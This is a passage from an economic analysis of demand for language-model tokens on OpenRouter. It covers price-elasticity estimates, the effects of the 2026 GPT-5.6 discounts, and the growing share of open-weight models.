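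The instruments predict price and group share strongly, with F-statistics (a measure of predictive power) of 181 and 75. It is much more doubtful that they affect use only through price and group share. An author with several excellent models may attract customers to all of them through its reputation. New rivals may also enter a group because demand for it is growing.

The results give another reason for doubt. In a simpler version without groups, using the instruments changes the price coefficient from −0.78 to −0.53. If hidden quality were the main problem, correcting for it should have made the coefficient more negative, as it did for Demirer and colleagues when they added model effects. Shifts in use within products could explain the opposite change, but so could poor instruments. Lisk's equation has no product effects to remove lasting differences in quality, so the estimate depends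 heavily on the instruments.

Lisk also repeated the estimate using only weeks in which a product contained the same models as in its previous observed week, and the average elasticity became −0.84. This restriction rules out distortion from models entering or leaving a product, but not from users switching between the models inside it.

### The assumed outside option

The model needs the outside option's share, which OpenRouter doesn't record. Lisk assumes the market is twice the observed use, which puts the outside share at one half every week, and then tries other multiples. The last column of the table is calculated from Lisk's figures, as explained below.

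| Market size relative to observed use | Outside share | α | σ | Average own-price elasticity | α × outside share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.333 | −0.242 | 0.82 | −1.10 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.211 | 0.78 | −0.78 | −0.11 |
| 2.5 | 0.6 | −0.119 | 0.92 | −1.21 | −0.07 |
| 3 | 0.667 | −0.029 | 1.03 | +0.75 | −0.02 |

The average own-price elasticity can be above or below minus 1, depending on an assumption that nobody can check. In the last row, σ is above 1, which is outside the model's valid range, and the elasticity has the wrong sign. Lisk therefore treats the level of price sensitivity as suggestive and relies more on the difference between groups.

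α and σ vary with the assumed market size, which is odd because changing the market size shifts the left side of the equation by the same amount for every product in a given week, and the week effects should absorb that shift completely. In *Demand estimation without knowledge of outside good shares*, Bugni, Horowitz and Zhang (2026) cite earlier work that uses this property to keep a wrong market size from affecting estimates of the ordinary logit model. Lisk's calculation may therefore differ from the published equation, which is a reason for caution about every number in the table.

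The model also implies an elasticity for total use on the platform. Let S be the combined share of all 20 products, so that the outside share is 1 − S. If all their prices rise by the same percentage, nobody has a reason to switch between them, and σ drops out. The logarithm of S/(1 − S) then changes by α for each unit change in log price, which gives

d ln S / d ln p = α × (1 − S) = −0.211 × 0.5 ≈ −0.11

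By this calculation, a 10 percent fall in every price on OpenRouter would raise total use by only about 1 percent. But this result depends on the assumed outside share. In Lisk's data, the products' combined share is set at one half every week, regardless of price, so the data contain no instance of users joining or leaving the platform. The elasticity of minus 0.11 is based on switching between products, and the form of the equation extends it to the outside option.

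The real outside option is mostly buying tokens elsewhere. Nagle and Yue estimated that OpenRouter has about 1 percent of the market. If that is right, the outside share is close to 99 percent, and Lisk's model already fails at an outside share of 67 percent.

Researchers commonly assume a market size. Bugni and colleagues report a survey of 29 papers in leading economics journals that used a related model, 24 of which relied on ad hoc assumptions about market size. They show that when the outside share is unknown, the data are usually compatible with a range of elasticities. The range can still be informative if researchers have a good idea of the share, but for OpenRouter they would first need to decide which tokens and possible users belong to the market.

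### Growth over time

A simpler method is to compare total use with the average price over time. In Lisk's data, weekly use tripled from 3.23 trillion to 9.89 trillion tokens in six months. But the average input price barely moved in 2025, and Demirer and colleagues found that the average output price fluctuated between about $2 and $4. whoisnnamdi reads the same chart as showing that the price paid increased, and suggests that the launch of the Claude 4 models in May 2025 caused the increase.

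When the price moves so little, the calculation can't give a meaningful elasticity. If use triples while the average price falls by 5 percent, the implied elasticity is minus 21, but if the price rises by 5 percent, it is plus 23.

The flat average price also does not account for the move to better models. During 2025, the median Intelligence Index score of the models used on OpenRouter, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44. A price index adjusted for quality would fall steeply, but how far depends on how one values the improvement. If use tripled while the adjusted price halved, the elasticity would be about minus 1.6, but if the adjusted price fell by 90 percent for the same increase in use, it would be about minus 0.5.

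Both figures also rest on the assumption that price caused all of the growth, although the number of active models in Lisk's data rose from 31 to 51 over the same six months. To isolate the long-run effect of price, researchers would need a lasting price change that affected only some users, but all users face the same public price list.

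## Price cuts, new releases and switching between cheap and frontier models

Open-weight models were far cheaper than closed models in 2025, but most of OpenRouter's tokens still went to closed ones. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed models of similar measured intelligence, and Nagle and Yue put the average difference at 87 percent. Tunguz (2025) reported that open-weight models' share of tokens stayed around 22 to 25 percent, apart from a brief rise to 35 percent in mid-2025.

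### The savings users passed up

Nagle and Yue combined OpenRouter's prices and token counts with benchmark scores. They looked for cases where users chose a closed model although a cheaper open-weight model with a better score was available, and calculated that switching would have cut the average price by more than 70 percent. Extrapolating to the whole market, they estimated a saving of $24.8 billion for 2025, about 71 percent of the smallest of their three estimates of market size.

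The calculation assumes that both models use the same number of tokens, although some models use more than others for the same task. That difference alone is unlikely to eliminate the saving, because a model that costs 87 percent less per token would have to use more than seven times as many tokens to cost more overall.

Differences in quality that benchmarks miss are a bigger problem. A model can score well on a benchmark and still fail more often at a particular company's work. If users had learned this from their own tests, they were getting better results for the extra money, and switching would have saved them less than it appeared. Nagle and Yue also suggest switching costs, brand loyalty and poor information as reasons users kept paying more. Some companies may also distrust a model's developer or the hosts that serve it.

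Switching models is easy on OpenRouter, but developers still have to check that the new model works with their software. At Descript, for example, testing a new model used to take a couple of hours of work and a week of waiting, but now takes an hour or two (OpenRouter, 2026).

Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40 percent of users who started with Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it five months later. Later groups of new users left faster. Aubakirova and colleagues think the early users stayed because the model was the first to solve a problem they had. But users who had built their software around a model would also stay, even if a cheaper one were now good enough. It is equally unclear why the Azure firms sent nearly all their use to one model.

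### What happened when new models arrived

*Demand for LLMs* (2025), an earlier study of OpenRouter by Demirer's co-author Fradkin, examined how model releases affected the use of other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost one for one after its release in February 2025. The two had the same list price, so users were responding to quality. Their quick move also shows that switching costs can be low, at least between versions of the same company's model.

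Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much cheaper model, added volume without visible losses for other models, and so did xAI's coding model Grok Code Fast 1 later that year. Low prices may have led developers to do more with language models, but some of the new volume could have come from customers who had been buying elsewhere. xAI also made Grok Code Fast 1 free for a time in several coding tools. On a platform growing as fast as OpenRouter, a rival model can lose business without its token count falling if it grows less than it otherwise would have.

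### The GPT-5.6 discounts

A price cut on an existing model is a cleaner test of how demand responds to price than a new release, because the model doesn't change. OpenAI made two such cuts in the summer of 2026. Its GPT-5.6 family had three versions. Sol was the most capable, Terra was the mid-range model and Luna was the cheapest. On 27 July, OpenAI began a 50 percent discount on Terra and Luna through OpenRouter. Three days later it also cut its list prices, by 20 percent for Terra and 80 percent for Luna. The OpenRouter discount applied on top of the list-price cuts until 14 August.

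The new list prices per million input tokens were $2 for Terra and $0.20 for Luna, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). The other prices in this table are calculated from the percentage cuts.

| Model | Input price at launch | 27 to 29 July | 30 July to 14 August | After 14 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | $2.50 | $1.25 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| Luna | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.10 | $0.20 |

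OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares average daily use during the discount with average daily use from 8 to 26 July. Use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and use of Luna 13.8-fold, while use of Sol, which stayed at full price, rose 1.11-fold. For Terra, the implied elasticity is

ε = ln 5.6 / ln 0.4 = −1.88

The next table gives the same calculation for both models, using the full discounts of 60 and 90 percent. It also shows how the result changes after dividing by Sol's growth.

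| | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Use relative to 8–26 July | 5.6 | 13.8 |
| Price relative to launch | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Implied elasticity | −1.88 | −1.14 |
| Elasticity after allowing for Sol's growth | −1.77 | −1.09 |
| Spending relative to 8–26 July | 2.24 | 1.38 |

Both elasticities are below −1, and spending on both models rose. But the full discounts did not apply during the first three days. Averaging the logarithm of the price over all 19 days gives elasticities of about −1.96 for Terra and −1.28 for Luna. Spending on Luna is especially sensitive to those three days, when the model cost five times as much as it did afterwards. If Luna had been used equally every day, spending on it would have been about 2.2 times the earlier level instead of 1.4 times.

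A more serious problem is that the models launched on 9 July, so the comparison period covers their first weeks on sale. If use of each model would have reached twice its July average without the discount, the discount would explain only a 2.8-fold rise for Terra and a 6.9-fold rise for Luna. The elasticities would then be −1.12 for Terra and −0.84 for Luna, and the discount would have reduced spending on Luna by about 30 percent.

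Sol launched on the same day and grew by only 11 percent, which is evidence against a general surge. But developers may try a flagship model straight away and take longer to build a cheap one into high-volume software. Sol also competes with Terra and Luna, so if their discounts drew users away from it, the comparison exaggerates the effect of price. On the other hand, Terra competed with an even more heavily discounted Luna, and might have gained more if it alone had been discounted.

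OpenAI then gave Sol its own 50 percent discount from 17 August, and OpenRouter reports that Sol's use jumped immediately. This is probably the best evidence that price caused much of the earlier increase, because Sol's use had been fairly steady for weeks before the discount.

### Where the extra tokens came from

Terra and Luna's combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7 to 7.8 percent. Other companies' models lost 5.3 percentage points and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9, so OpenRouter concludes that about three quarters of the gain came from outside OpenAI.

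Competitors' share fell from 92.9 to 87.6 percent, but OpenRouter says their token use rose modestly. Both can be true because shares always add up to 100 percent, so one model's growth can lower the others' share even if all its new tokens are additional. If total use on OpenRouter grew by about 6 percent, competitors' share could have fallen this much without them losing any tokens. The change in shares therefore doesn't show that three quarters of the extra tokens came from competitors.

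Switching among OpenAI's own models seems to have mattered more than OpenRouter's summary implies. Competitors lost about 6 percent of their share, while OpenAI's other models lost more than a quarter of theirs. If Terra and Luna had only added new tokens, both groups would have lost the same proportion of their share.

Some of the increase may also have come from people moving to OpenRouter from other providers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026) shows that Amazon's cloud customers received the list-price cuts on the same day. The further 50 percent cut applied to purchases through OpenRouter, which gave people buying the models elsewhere a reason to move.

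### Use rose again after the discount ended

OpenRouter's discount ended on 14 August, which doubled the price of both models. Yet their combined daily use over the next six days averaged 38% more than during the discount. If the price change had caused this increase, the elasticity would be about +0.46, meaning that higher prices raised demand. Sol's discount began during those six days, which should have made an increase even less likely.

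A stable demand curve can't explain this, so demand itself must have grown. OpenRouter attributed the higher use mostly to "a few whales", or very large customers. Of the more than 100,000 customers who used Terra or Luna during the discount, about 32 percent used them again afterwards, and 18 percent used them at least as heavily as before. The count excludes accounts that OpenRouter classes as churned, which may make retention look better than it was.

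Some customers may have tested the models while they were cheap and then built them into their products. In that case, the increase during the discount understates the discount's full effect, because part of it came later. But a few large customers could also have increased their usage for reasons unrelated to price. Six days of data are too few to tell these explanations apart, and the last day may be incomplete.

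### Why this is not a Jevons paradox

OpenRouter's title refers to the Jevons paradox, but higher spending on two models doesn't show that total spending rose. If a developer who uses 10 million tokens a day at $3 per million switches to Luna at $0.10 per million and triples their use, their daily bill falls from $30 to $3. Total market revenue then falls even though Luna's rises. OpenRouter reports the effect of the discounts in tokens and token shares, which can't show how often this happened.

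The Jevons paradox also concerns how efficiently a resource is used. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* says the list-price cuts passed on savings from making the models more efficient to run, which fits Jevons's argument. The additional 50 percent cut was a temporary promotion and did not come from a gain in efficiency.

The discounts show that users of cheap models can respond strongly when one of them gets much cheaper. Terra's elasticity is much stronger than about minus 0.96, the strongest response Lisk's model allows for any product, although Lisk mostly studied smaller price changes.

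### The shift to open-weight models in 2026

By June 2026, Tunguz was reporting that open-weight models had 69.1 percent of the OpenRouter tokens that could be assigned to either an open-weight or a closed model. Their share had risen from the roughly 30 percent that Aubakirova and colleagues had described as an equilibrium. Tunguz also found that use of open-weight models jumped when new models launched, and that the leading open-weight developer kept changing.

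A figure from November is slightly higher, with open-weight models at 71.7 percent of OpenRouter's tokens, up from 26.8 percent a year earlier. It comes from an AI-generated summary, in SnipVote's *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (2026), of a post with the same title by Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues (2026). The post announced a partnership between OpenRouter and Hugging Face, a site where developers publish open-weight models. The partnership could push the share higher, because Hugging Face now sends its users' language-model requests through OpenRouter.

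The shift extends beyond OpenRouter. Vercel, which runs a competing marketplace, found that open-weight models processed 56 percent of its tokens in August 2026, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026). The average price per token fell by 23.2 percent. But *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) calls all existing measurements of open-weight adoption "incredibly imprecise".

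Closed models lost share on OpenRouter even though their volume grew. The platform's daily volume grew nearly 25-fold between late November 2025 and October 2026. Given the two shares from SnipVote, use of closed models grew roughly tenfold and use of open-weight models more than sixtyfold. Existing closed-model use was too small to account for the shift, so much of it must have come from new work or new customers.

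The change in spending is smaller because closed models cost more. In SnipVote's summary, a closed-model token costs four times as much as an open-weight one. At that ratio, open-weight models' 71.7 percent of tokens would be about 39 percent of spending. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) says that tokens from premium developers cost 10 to 30 times as much. At those ratios, the open-weight share of spending would be 8 to 20 percent.

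Total spending also grew much less than token use in the spring of 2026. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) reported in June that OpenRouter's volume had nearly tripled since March, while its revenue per token had fallen by about 60 percent. OpenRouter's revenue is a percentage of customer spending, so that spending rose by about 20 percent if both changes cover the same months.

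### Price or quality?

A growing price advantage doesn't seem to explain the shift. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models in OpenRouter's catalog, found that closed models cost a median of 5.6 times as much as open-weight ones. It found no measurable change in that gap between 2023 and 2026, but the 95 percent interval is wide, running from a 23 percent narrowing each year to an 86 percent widening.

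The ratio of open-weight to closed-model tokens rose 6.9-fold, from 0.37 in late 2025 to 2.53 a year later. If the elasticity of this ratio with respect to the price ratio is minus 2, the price gap would have had to widen roughly 2.6-fold over that year to produce the shift, which is well outside the interval. If demand responded more strongly, a smaller change would be enough, but the catalog shows no clear sign of any change.

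Better quality is a more likely explanation, though not simply because open-weight models caught up with the frontier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by three points on the Intelligence Index in September, and cites an average lag of about four months. In December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the lag at about three months. Nagle and Yue found in 2025 that leading open-weight models typically matched closed ones within months, so the lag may not have changed much.

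Most of the tokens don't go to the best open-weight models. Raschka ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first among them, but in early December it processed 4.98 trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter, about one sixteenth as many as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017. The "Flash" models are smaller and cheaper. Their use may have grown because they became good enough for many more tasks, and users then chose them for their price. OpenRouter says that agentic work drove the rise of an earlier version, DeepSeek V4 Flash. An agent may call a model many times to complete one task, so a low price per token matters more.

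If so, the effect can't be divided between price and quality. Low prices alone had not attracted most users in 2025, and better quality would have had less effect if the models had been expensive.

Many customers still pay for frontier models where a cheaper one performs nearly as well. In September 2026, OpenRouter customers spent more on Claude Opus 5 for classification than on any other model. When OpenRouter tested Opus on 3,080 banking questions, it classified 84.4 percent correctly, compared with 81.0 percent for Jev 1.13, a specialized model. Opus cost $2.42 per thousand requests and Jev cost $0.11.
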